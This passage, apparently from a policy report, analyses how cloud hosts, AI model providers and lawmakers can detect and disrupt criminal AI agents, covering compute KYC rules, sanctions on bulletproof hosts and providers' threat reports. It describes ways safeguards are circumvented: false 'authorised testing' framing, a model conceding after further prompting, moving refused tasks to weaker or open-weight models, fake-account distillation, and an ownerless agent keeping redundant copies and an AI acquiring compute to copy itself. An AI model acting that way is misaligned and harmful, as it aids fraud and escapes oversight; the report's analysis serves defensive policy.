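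| About each machine | How busy its AI chips are | At some companies | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Contents | Code and data | No, by design | Not applicable |

The name and address would help the police most, but the customer can fake them. The company's own measurements are hard to fake but show little about crime. In the running example, the hosting company would know that a small machine had run all month and that its customer had paid the bill.

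These measurements suit the main concern of *Governing Through the Cloud*, the oversight of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In 2024, training such a model kept tens of thousands of AI chips busy at a fairly steady rate, with little internet traffic. Criminal software has no such pattern. For example, a program that looks for flawed smart contracts reads public blockchains and sends short requests to an AI model on another company's servers, as many lawful trading programs do.

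A hosting company can also see which internet addresses a server exchanges data with, though encryption usually hides the content. Some cloud companies offer "confidential computing", which hides a customer's data from the company even during processing. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that this technology could one day let customers prove what kind of work they are doing without revealing their data. Criminals would not volunteer such proof, so it would help against crime only if companies required it from every customer.

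Hosting companies therefore depend heavily on complaints, and some crimes produce many more complaints than others. When an agent breaks into a company's network, the victim's records may contain the address of the attacking server, and the victim can look up which company hosts it. When an agent empties a smart contract, the public ledger shows a crypto address but no server address, so the victim would not know which hosting company to contact.

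### Switching a server off

*Governing Through the Cloud* rates closing an account as highly feasible and says cloud companies do it widely. They cannot currently stop a particular AI model wherever it runs, because that would require looking inside customers' machines. A court can usefully order a company to close a named account, but not to shut down every copy of a criminal program. Stablecoin issuers have the same limitation, since an order to them must identify an address.

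Closing the account stops the software but leaves the money where it is. In the running example, the owner could continue from another machine with the same 100,000 USDT. But if the server held the only copy of the wallet's keys and the company erased the disk, nobody could spend the money. Tether could still freeze the tokens and reissue them to the victim, but bitcoin would be permanently lost.

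Companies therefore have good reason to copy a disk before they erase it, where the law allows. The copy may also contain evidence, as the Icelandic server did in the Samourai Wallet case. American officials have complained that foreign hackers replace their servers and destroy evidence before investigators can obtain it through the courts. Police may prefer that a company leave a server running for a few days while they collect records, although the criminal operation could steal from someone else in that time.

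How much a closure hurts depends on how long each server lasts and how long a replacement takes. If a server lasts L days on average and a replacement takes R days, the share of time that the operation runs is

L / (L + R)

| Average life of a server | Replacement takes 1 hour | Replacement takes 1 day | Replacement takes 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 99% | 75% | 30% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 97% | 81% |

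When hosting companies detect abuse faster, criminals lose each server sooner, and identity checks make them wait longer for a replacement. Neither measure achieves much without the other. The lost time also hurts some crimes more than others. A scam operation that chats with thousands of victims a day loses income whenever it is offline, while a thief with savings can wait for a new server.

Software without an owner is harder to get back online, because a program that has stopped cannot rent a new server. It would need a second copy running on another server. If each copy ran 97% of the time and the closures were unrelated, both would be down only about 0.1% of the time. The second server would raise the monthly bills in the running example to 2,200 dollars, and the 100,000 dollars would last 45 months instead of 50. If companies told one another about abusive customers, both copies would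 be more likely to go down together.

### KYC for computing power

The proposal to treat cloud companies somewhat like banks comes mainly from research on AI safety. In October 2023, Egan and Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers. Microsoft had already suggested something similar, and a 2021 presidential order had called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Egan and Heim worked out how a scheme for AI developers could operate.

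Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, about the amount needed to train the leading models of the time. A cloud company already counts the hours that each customer uses its chips, so it can calculate the total without looking at any code or data. They suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold would have to name its directors and real owners and explain the purpose of the work. The cloud company would report high-risk customers to the government and cut off any customer that failed the checks.

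Egan and Heim took several lessons from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also learned to split large cash payments into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to do the same by dividing a large project among several accounts or companies. Cloud companies could catch this by sharing information, but antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors. Egan and Heim thought a careful scheme could avoid the problem, because US agencies had said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

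They did not design the scheme to catch ordinary criminals. They acknowledged that smaller models can help with malicious hacking, but thought monitoring all AI computing would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. In a footnote, they raised the possibility that an AI agent might try to obtain more computing power to copy itself, and said companies should make sure each customer is a legitimate legal entity. They also suggested light identity checks for all cloud customers, with thorough ones only above the threshold.

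### The American proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American companies that rent out computing to check the identity of all foreign customers, however small, and to report any who trained a very large AI model that could help with hacking.

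These duties rest on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

| Part of the proposal | What it would require or allow | Order behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on direct customers | American companies verify their foreign customers | 2021 order, which still stands |
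| Identity checks by foreign resellers | American companies deal only with foreign resellers that verify their own customers | 2023 order, revoked |
| Reports on AI training | American companies report foreign customers who train very large models | 2023 order, revoked |
| Special measures | The Commerce Department restricts accounts linked to particular foreign people or countries | 2021 order, which still stands |

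The identity checks would cover most kinds of rented computing, including free trials and small virtual servers. A provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and login addresses. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who controlled a customer company or owned at least 25% of it. Each provider could choose its own method, as long as it could form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

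If a company could not verify a customer, it could refuse the account or monitor it more closely while it kept trying. Its written procedures would also have to cover honest customers who failed the check. A company that learned of hacking by a foreign reseller's customers would have to report it, close the accounts involved and end its relationship with the reseller within 30 days.

The Commerce Department had asked for views on the idea in 2021 and received 21 comments. Supporters wanted broad record-keeping duties. Others objected that hackers know how to avoid identity checks, that the cost would be substantial, and that foreign customers would move to companies outside the United States. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, accepted the aim of the 2024 proposal but argued that its flaws would make it ineffective.

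### Where American policy stands in late 2026

The 2024 proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as a proposal in 2025. The Commerce Department could still adopt the identity checks on direct customers under the 2021 order, but it would need another legal basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers.

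Since then, the government has concentrated on keeping Chinese companies from renting AI chips they are not allowed to buy. A rule on chip exports to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, borrows a method from bank regulation. It includes a condition that the buyer use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access.

In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The bill could give companies a clear place to send what they notice, but unlike banks, they would have no duty to report, so the system would depend on their willingness to report paying customers.

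The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers customers whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau says in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip controls through data centres in third countries.

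The November rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers, which could occasionally expose a criminal's shell company. But a thief from a country the rule does not cover could easily pass the ownership check. The rule also applies only to large amounts of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could change.

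### Why limits on computing power miss crime

Suppose a criminal operation stops paying a model provider and runs its own AI model on eight rented chips. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. If the chips never stopped, they would perform

8 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23

operations in a year. Biden's order set its initial reporting line for very large models at 10^26 operations:

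10^26 / (2.5 × 10^23) ≈ 400

The eight chips would take 400 years to reach the threshold. Even this comparison overstates how close a criminal would come, because the threshold counts only operations used to train a model. A criminal can run a model that somebody else has trained, which would add nothing to the total.

At an invented price of two dollars an hour for each chip, a thief who spent the whole 100,000 dollars in the running example could buy 50,000 chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^23 operations. That too is below the line, by a factor of about 550.

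The November rule measures the speed of the chips in use instead of adding up operations over time. Its unit is a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit corresponds to about 750 such chips:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750

Eight chips would come to about 1% of that limit.

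A much lower threshold would cover more criminals, but also many universities and small companies. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below their threshold and a few far above it. That makes it easy to identify the leading AI developers, but the threshold is almost useless for identifying thieves, who would be far below it with most other customers.

### Would identity checks do better?

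The identity checks in the 2024 proposal have no minimum price, so they would cover the 200-dollar server in the running example. They could make renting a new server slower and riskier for a criminal, and would leave a record for the police. But even among their direct customers, American companies would have to verify only foreign ones, and they would identify those from information the customers had provided themselves. Someone who gave an American name, address and payment card might never be verified. The Commerce Department recognised this problem and asked whether the information would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

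A criminal can also apply to several companies. If each company's check caught a false identity 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of three companies would accept it would be

1 − 0.3^3 ≈ 97%

Better identity checks help, but only to a degree, because someone with a false identity needs to get past just one hosting company. If each company caught 80% of false identities, someone who tried three would still have about an even chance of getting a server. The real chance is probably lower, since companies that use similar software tend to reject the same documents. By contrast, someone who cashes out crypto has to pass both the exchange's check and the bank's.

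Resellers rent servers from a large company and sublet them, so the large company may know only the reseller. Nested exchanges create the same weakness. The proposal treated American resellers as cloud companies with their own duties, but the duties it set for foreign resellers depended on the order that Trump revoked. The Commerce Department could still use the special measures against a foreign reseller with a pattern of helping hackers, but it would first have to investigate, consult other departments and publish its decision, which would take effect 30 days later.

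Thieves who use stolen accounts avoid identity checks because the provider has already checked the real owner. Anthropic's cases show that thieves can use a victim's access to an AI model for weeks, and a stolen cloud account also gives them machines. The victim will probably notice eight extra AI chips on the bill, but a large company could easily overlook an extra 200 dollars. Unusual logins and sudden changes in spending are better signs of theft than the customer's identity documents.

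The proposed checks would also not cover foreign companies or the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Egan and Heim could expect an American-only scheme to have worldwide effect because the United States dominates the supply of computing for very large AI models. But ordinary servers are available in almost every country, so an American rule has much less reach over a small criminal operation.

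### Markets for spare computing

Some networks, such as Akash, let people rent out spare computers in return for crypto. Such a network may have no company that runs all the machines or approves each customer, so it isn't obvious whom a government would send an order to.

The 2024 proposal might have applied to the individual owners of the computers, because it defined an American provider as any US person, including an individual, who offers infrastructure as a service. Someone in the US who rented out one spare machine might therefore have needed a written customer identification programme and an annual certificate. Many such owners would probably have ignored the rule or left the market. As in decentralised finance, the people who run the network's website or develop its software are easier for a government to find.

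These markets also carry risks for a criminal. Each machine has a physical location and an owner who can unplug it. The owner may also be able to read its memory, and could steal an operation's money if the wallet keys are kept there. Confidential computing reduces this risk, but only on machines that support it. An operation could move its work among many owners so that losing one would matter little. But the market is still small enough that a sudden closure of the network's main services could affect most of its customers at once.

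### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies, known as "bulletproof" hosts, cater to criminals. They ignore complaints or warn their customers about them, and they usually charge more than ordinary hosts. Better monitoring would not help, because these companies already have a good idea of what their customers do.

In 2018 Dutch police seized the computers of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) describes what researchers found in its internal databases. MaxiDed ran a marketplace where other merchants offered servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. The researchers found few chokepoints in the supply chain, because if one supplier closed its accounts, plenty of others could replace it.

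MaxiDed could replace its servers as easily as the spammers had replaced theirs, but its profit margins were so thin that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. This is a good argument for the reseller checks in the 2024 proposal. Legitimate companies supplied the servers, and requiring them to end relationships with abusive resellers within 30 days could have raised a marketplace's costs repeatedly. The researchers also suggested taking down the platform itself, as the Dutch police had done.

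Past closures had large effects, but some did not last. In November 2008 the network companies that connected McColo, a Californian host, to the internet cut it off. McColo's customers included the operators of several large spam networks, and worldwide spam volume fell by more than half almost overnight. Spammers found other hosts, and by the following March, according to Google, the volume was back to its earlier level. A few disconnections had still been useful, because they reduced spam for about four months.

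More recent action has relied on sanctions as well as police raids. On 11 February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied servers to members of the LockBit ransomware gang. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to do business with the company. In the same week, Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam, removing machines that its customers were using.

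On 1 July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg whose customers included ransomware gangs and sellers of password-stealing software. The Treasury also listed a crypto address that had received more than $350,000. About three weeks later, the security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's network addresses move to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza four months later, on 19 November.

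On the same day, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg host whose customers include ransomware gangs. Aeza's response suggests that a host in a country that does not cooperate can change its name faster than other governments can sanction it under the new one. Its customers may hardly notice, since their software can stay on the same machines. Sanctions still make it harder for the host to buy equipment, connect to foreign networks and collect payments, including in USDT.

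Seizing servers cuts customers off immediately, but it requires police with jurisdiction over the building. In November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from another bulletproof host, which took thousands of virtual servers offline. The host had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022. Each investigation could have dealt with one customer at a time, but the seizure interrupted thousands at once and gave police a chance to identify them.

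A criminal service can recover within months of a takedown. In May 2025, Microsoft and several police forces disrupted Lumma, a service that rents out password-stealing software, and seized or blocked about 2,300 of its web domains. The security company Trend Micro found that the number of accounts Lumma targeted was close to normal by July. Lumma's operators had also moved some of their infrastructure from an American company to Russian ones. Nobody had arrested the main developer, so the people who knew how to rebuild the service were still free to do it.

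The operation in the running example could use a bulletproof host, but it would cost more. If the host charged five times the normal price (a made-up figure), the operation's total bills would rise from 2,000 to 2,800 dollars a month, and its money would last about 36 months instead of 50. It would also share the host with ransomware gangs, who attract much more police attention than a single thief. If the police raided the host, software that nobody maintained might not survive, while a human owner could rebuild the operation in a few days.

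### The burden on lawful customers

Identity checks would affect everyone who rents a server, and most of these customers have done nothing wrong. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal to require the checks would apply to between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure counts the main American providers, and the upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not resell cloud services. About 99% of these resellers have 500 or fewer employees, and a small reseller would find it harder than Amazon to run an identity programme.

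Suppose a check costs two dollars, and a company opens a million accounts a year, 1,000 of them for criminals. If the checks turn away 30% of the criminals, the company spends 2 million dollars to refuse 300 people, or about 6,700 dollars each. If each of the 300 would otherwise have stolen 100,000 dollars, the prevented thefts would cover the cost of the checks if one in 15 gave up instead of going to another company. That seems achievable, but the figures are invented and leave out both the honest customers refused by mistake and the value to the police of better records.

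Mature compliance systems can become expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent 40.7 billion dollars in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. Their own scheme would have cost much less because it covered only a few customers with very large budgets. Checking everyone who rents a small server would bring hosting companies closer to the banks' situation, with less revenue per customer to cover the checks, since a server may cost only a few dollars a month.

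Privacy is a stronger objection than cost for some customers. Journalists and political activists may have good reasons not to give their names to a company that a government can order to disclose them. Identity records are also valuable to thieves, and the proposal would have spread them across many small companies. The Commerce Department tried to limit the harm by leaving out national identification numbers and restricting access to staff who needed the records. It also argued that the proposal was consistent with privacy laws such as the European Union's.

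Looking inside customers' machines would be far more intrusive than asking for their names. Businesses keep medical records, trade secrets and private messages on rented servers, and would probably leave a hosting company that read them. Egan and Heim compared this tension to the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI over access to a locked phone. They preferred chip-hours and similar measurements, which work for large AI projects but not for the server in the running example.

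Companies could instead limit thorough checks to accounts that give cause for suspicion. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests spot checks for less risky customers, including checks that follow a report. If 5,000 of the million accounts drew a credible complaint, the two-dollar checks would cost 10,000 dollars instead of 2 million, and most customers would never have to show a document. A criminal asked for documents would probably abandon the account, which would at least close it. Operations that never drew a complaint, such as one that steals only from smart contracts, would not face a check.

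## What can the providers of AI models detect and refuse?

The provider of an AI model can often read the instructions behind a crime, which a bank, a stablecoin issuer or a hosting company rarely can. It can refuse the request or close the account. But organised customers have returned with new accounts within days, and when one model refused a task, some have sent it to another. Providers can do the most to hinder difficult hacking, because most other parts of an automated criminal operation work well enough with weaker models or no model.

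### What an agent sends to its provider

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and usually has no memory between requests, so at each step an agent resends its standing instructions, the work so far and the result of the last tool it used. If the agent in the running example has instructions to find flawed smart contracts and withdraw the money, the provider receives those instructions with every request.

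Criminals also use AI models for paperwork that a bank would never see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose staff had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim, including an estimate of how much to demand in the final request for money. Some users identified themselves as scam workers, and one who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation.

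Other customers hide what they are doing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a hacker who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. In standing instructions, the hacker told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. A customer can also divide the work among providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for its fake personas, another company's model to suggest replies to its paid workers, and a third model for pictures, so no provider saw the whole business. Some customers use services that do not keep the content of requests, so investigators have little to read afterwards.

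The provider sees a payment only if the agent's requests mention it. Requests that do may include the crypto address, which is all Tether needs to freeze the tokens.

### Identity checks, classifiers and refusals

Anthropic does not fully check every customer's identity, but it says its systems can trigger a full check when they detect signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from a country it does not serve. It says it bans accounts that fail. This approach, like the spot checks researchers have suggested for cloud companies, misses criminals whose accounts look normal.

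Providers can also reserve their most capable models for customers they have vetted. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the public. For biology, it argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to provide the most advanced abilities, because a classifier cannot reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm.

A classifier is a program that scores requests or answers for signs of a particular kind of misuse. After the data-theft case, Anthropic began developing one for that type of attack. Fraud is harder to classify because the wording is often innocent. Potential victims also paste scam messages into chatbots to ask whether they are genuine. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. A classifier that blocked every scam message would therefore refuse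 more potential victims than scammers.

Providers can detect some misuse only by comparing many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One agent stealing for one owner produces no such pattern.

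The model itself may refuse a request, but a refusal does not always stop the user. Claude refused to write a weekly surveillance report for a user linked to Chinese security services, but after further prompting it gave the same user guidance on controlling ten named citizens. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

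### Bans and shared warnings

Closing an account works best when other companies know about it. Anthropic publishes the web domains and network addresses that criminals have used, and it gave Apple and Google details of the dating apps' store listings. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Cambodian scam network.

In October 2024, North Korean hackers opened four Claude accounts using network addresses and domains that security companies had already linked to them. This shared information allowed Anthropic's systems to ban two of the accounts before the hackers had sent any requests, and the hackers abandoned the other two. But their wider campaign continued and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims.

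Bans can also affect honest customers. On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. They included subscribers who paid 200 dollars a month, and some lost access to their work, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. OpenAI told users how to appeal but did not say how many accounts it had closed or why.

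*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, says that many of the users affected by OpenAI's mass account bans had resold or shared access, though others said they had done neither. It also describes a security researcher whom OpenAI had earlier banned for "Cyber Abuse". OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

### What the companies' threat reports show

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. At least seven of the ten cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report involve crime for money, including four kinds of fraud. Two of the seven operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report are scams, and most of the others are covert political influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, is entirely about one Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams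 and impersonated the police.

The table shows what the companies disclosed about six cases of crime for money.

| Case | First lead | How long it had run | What the company did besides banning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion from at least 17 organisations (Anthropic, 2025) | Its own investigators | About a month | Started work on a classifier and shared technical details |
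| North Koreans with false identities in remote IT jobs (Anthropic, 2025) | Public reports, then other companies | Not stated | Improved its matching of known warning signs |
| Telegram bot for romance scammers, with over 10,000 monthly users (Anthropic, 2025) | An independent researcher | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ransomware kits on sale for $400 to $1,200 (Anthropic, 2025) | Not stated | Since at least January 2025 | Added new ways to detect malware |
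| Dating apps with AI personas (Anthropic, 2026) | Not stated | At least two weeks | Warned other AI companies |
| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI, 2026) | WhatsApp | Not stated | Shared warning signs with companies and authorities |

Three of the four leads that the companies identified came from outsiders. Providers receive the text of nearly every request, but there are far too many to read, and providers often learn where to look from somebody else. In this respect they resemble hosting companies, which wait for complaints, more than their access to the text would suggest.

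The reports give little information about how long criminals had been active before a ban. The longest period in Anthropic's 2025 report is nine months, for a Chinese hacking campaign against Vietnamese organisations that was probably espionage. In the running example, a criminal who went unnoticed for nine months would spend 18,000 dollars on bills and have 82,000 left to continue elsewhere.

These cases cannot show how common financial crime is among AI users or what share of it providers catch. The companies choose which cases to publish and have reasons to look vigilant, and their reports cannot include operations they did not detect.

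Even the larger counts are incomplete. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it left out those with too little detail to study. The companies also know little about victims' losses. OpenAI's estimate that the Cambodian romance scam was taking in thousands of dollars a day comes from what the scammers wrote to ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it.

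### Alibaba and the 5,000 accounts

The best-documented test of account checks against an organised customer involves copying AI models, not stealing money. The copying is done by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic does not allow other companies to distil Claude.

In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September accusation covers over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

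Anthropic says that Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, and connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Some of these accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that a commercial intermediary ran them.

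Each account may have looked fairly ordinary. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day:

3,000,000 / 3,500 ≈ 860

This is about one request every 100 seconds, which a programmer with a few busy agents could also produce. The campaign was easier to recognise as a whole because Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

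If Anthropic's account is accurate, its sign-up checks did not keep out a determined organisation, and its bans only delayed the work. But Alibaba is a very large company, and few criminals could organise thousands of accounts. A thief's task is easier in one respect, because a single account is enough and the provider has no others to compare it with.

Account checks can still make replacement accounts more expensive. Suppose the provider in the running example detects the operation every ten days, and each new account costs 20 dollars (both figures are invented). The operation would pay an extra 60 dollars a month, and its money would last about 49 months instead of 50. If a strict identity check raised the price of a usable account to 300 dollars, the operation would pay an extra 900 dollars a month, and its money would last about 34 months, more than a year less than with 20-dollar accounts,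 even if detection did not improve.

Without government help, a provider can do little more than close accounts. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote that Anthropic was asking the US government for protection, but that export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

### Resellers of model access

Much of the traffic in Anthropic's distillation cases came through resellers. A reseller holds accounts with an AI provider and passes its own customers' requests through them. Some are ordinary businesses that have the provider's permission. Others sell access in countries the provider does not serve, and Chinese users call them "transfer stations". According to Anthropic, these services create thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen cards, and some use access keys stolen from real customers.

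When customers reach a model through a reseller, the provider can read each request but cannot see who sent it, much as an exchange cannot see the customers of another exchange nested inside it. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If the provider bans such an account over one customer's behaviour, the others may lose access too, while that customer can continue through the reseller's next account.

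Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. OpenAI has tried to restrict resellers' supply of accounts. Around 2 November 2026 it began to limit how many paid accounts customers can link to one device or payment card, 机器之心 reports, and a policy due to take effect on 20 November will require intermediaries to get its approval. The card limit should raise costs for anyone who needs hundreds of accounts, but it will hardly affect an operation that needs only one.

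Resellers are risky for their customers too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model, and it used its software to steal customers' login details. Other resellers save conversations and sell them to AI developers. A criminal who runs an agent through a reseller therefore lets a stranger read the agent's instructions, and perhaps its wallet keys if they appear in a request.

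### When another model will do

A customer refused by one provider can try another. Anthropic found a platform for biology researchers that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban and was using new identities within weeks. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, stopped trying to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker protections. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people the company bans increasingly seem to use several models.

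The provider with the weakest safeguards can undo some of the other providers' work. Shared warnings help only if that provider acts on them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no AI company can read the requests or close the account. Users can also alter the model to reduce refusals. In July 2026, FATF named open-weight models as a way to get around the safeguards of commercial ones. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it ran on local models.

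As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best commercial ones by some months. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may be narrowing the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba trained three generations of its Qwen models on Claude's answers, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way.

A few months matter more for some tasks than for others. Of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, only one, a distillation case, involved misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The criminals used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

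| Part of the loop | Would a weaker model do? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to scam victims | Yes | Most scammers whom OpenAI banned in 2025 asked for simple work such as translation |
| Using stolen passwords to take company data | Often | Hackers did this with models below Anthropic's strongest |
| Finding and exploiting new software flaws | Much less well | In tests on flawed smart contracts, the strongest model took far more than the next-best |
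| Moving and splitting money | No model needed | Ordinary scripts already do it |
| Paying bills | No model needed | A script can make a regular payment |

Hacking is the clearest exception. In the tests by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, the amount that the best models could steal from flawed contracts doubled about every three weeks. If that pace held, a model three months (13 weeks) behind would take about a twentieth as much:

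2^(13/3) ≈ 20

The tests used contracts with known flaws, and such rapid growth is unlikely to last, so the real gap could be much smaller. But a flawed contract can lose its money only once, and a rival or the contract's owner may use a better model to find the flaw before a thief with a weaker one does.

Cost can also discourage a move to an open-weight model. At the invented price of two dollars per chip-hour used earlier, running a model on eight chips around the clock would cost about 11,700 dollars a month, so the 100,000 dollars in the running example would last just over eight months. A small model on one chip would cost about 1,460 dollars a month, less than the present bill of 1,800. A scammer could probably use the small model, but a thief looking for hard-to-find flaws would have more reason to pay for the large one. Buying access to an open-weight model by the request would be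 cheaper still for light use, but the companies that sell it are also providers and can close accounts.

When the provider of the strongest model refuses criminal requests, defenders gain some months before similar abilities become freely available. Owners of smart contracts could use that time to find and repair flaws with the same model. Earlier access would do little to protect people against romance scams, because the models that scammers need are already on the market.

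## Who can be held responsible when software makes the payment?

If someone tells an AI agent to commit a crime, prosecutors can charge that person much as if no software had taken part. If an agent breaks the law without being told to, its owner may have committed no crime, though US sanctions law can still penalise the owner for a forbidden payment. If an agent has no owner, there may be nobody to punish, but governments can still freeze its money, order companies to stop serving it, and prosecute people who knowingly help it.

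### Deterring and disabling

Arrest and prosecution deter people who fear them, but freezing or closing an account disables an operation even if no one fears punishment. ACAMS Today, an anti-money-laundering magazine, argues that deterrence depends on how likely and how harsh the punishment is, and that neither would matter to an AI agent that set up a company to sell drugs.

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, argue that penalties could still work on some agents. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff would count a penalty as a cost. They propose a system of penalties for such agents that is separate from criminal law, so that courts would not have to decide whether software can be guilty. Suppose a crime brings in G dollars, and the authorities detect it with probability p, take the money back and impose a fine of F. The crime stops paying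 when

p × F > (1 − p) × G

If the agent in the running example could steal another 100,000 dollars with a 10% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed 900,000 dollars to deter it. The operation has only 100,000 dollars for a court to collect, and a fine of that size would deter the theft only if the chance of detection were above 50%. Penalties therefore work better on a lawful trading agent with plenty of capital than on a thief's software. The thief could also leave fines out of the software's goals.

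Withdrawing financial access, as the Bank of England blog post suggested for AI agents in general, can work whatever the agent's goals are. But it punishes nobody, and an owner who remains free can rebuild. The table shows whom the law can hold responsible in three situations.

| | Owner ordered the crime | Agent broke the law unasked | No owner to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | The owner, and helpers who knew | Often nobody, unless the owner was at fault in a way the offence covers | Helpers who knew |
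| Money laundering law | The owner, others who knowingly moved the money, and companies that neglected their checks | An owner who learns where the money came from and moves it anyway, and the same companies | Others who knowingly moved the money, and the same companies |
| US sanctions law | The owner and any company under US jurisdiction that took part, even without intent | The same | Companies and people under US jurisdiction that deal with a sanctioned party |

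### An owner who ordered the crime

An owner cannot escape a charge by saying that the software did the work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that in English law, someone who gets another person to commit a crime can be guilty of it even if the other person is not. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child but did not convict his wife.

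The same principle protects people whom an agent hires without telling them what the work is for. Someone who rents out a bank account because an agent offered 50 dollars may be innocent, but may be guilty if they suspected a crime and avoided asking.

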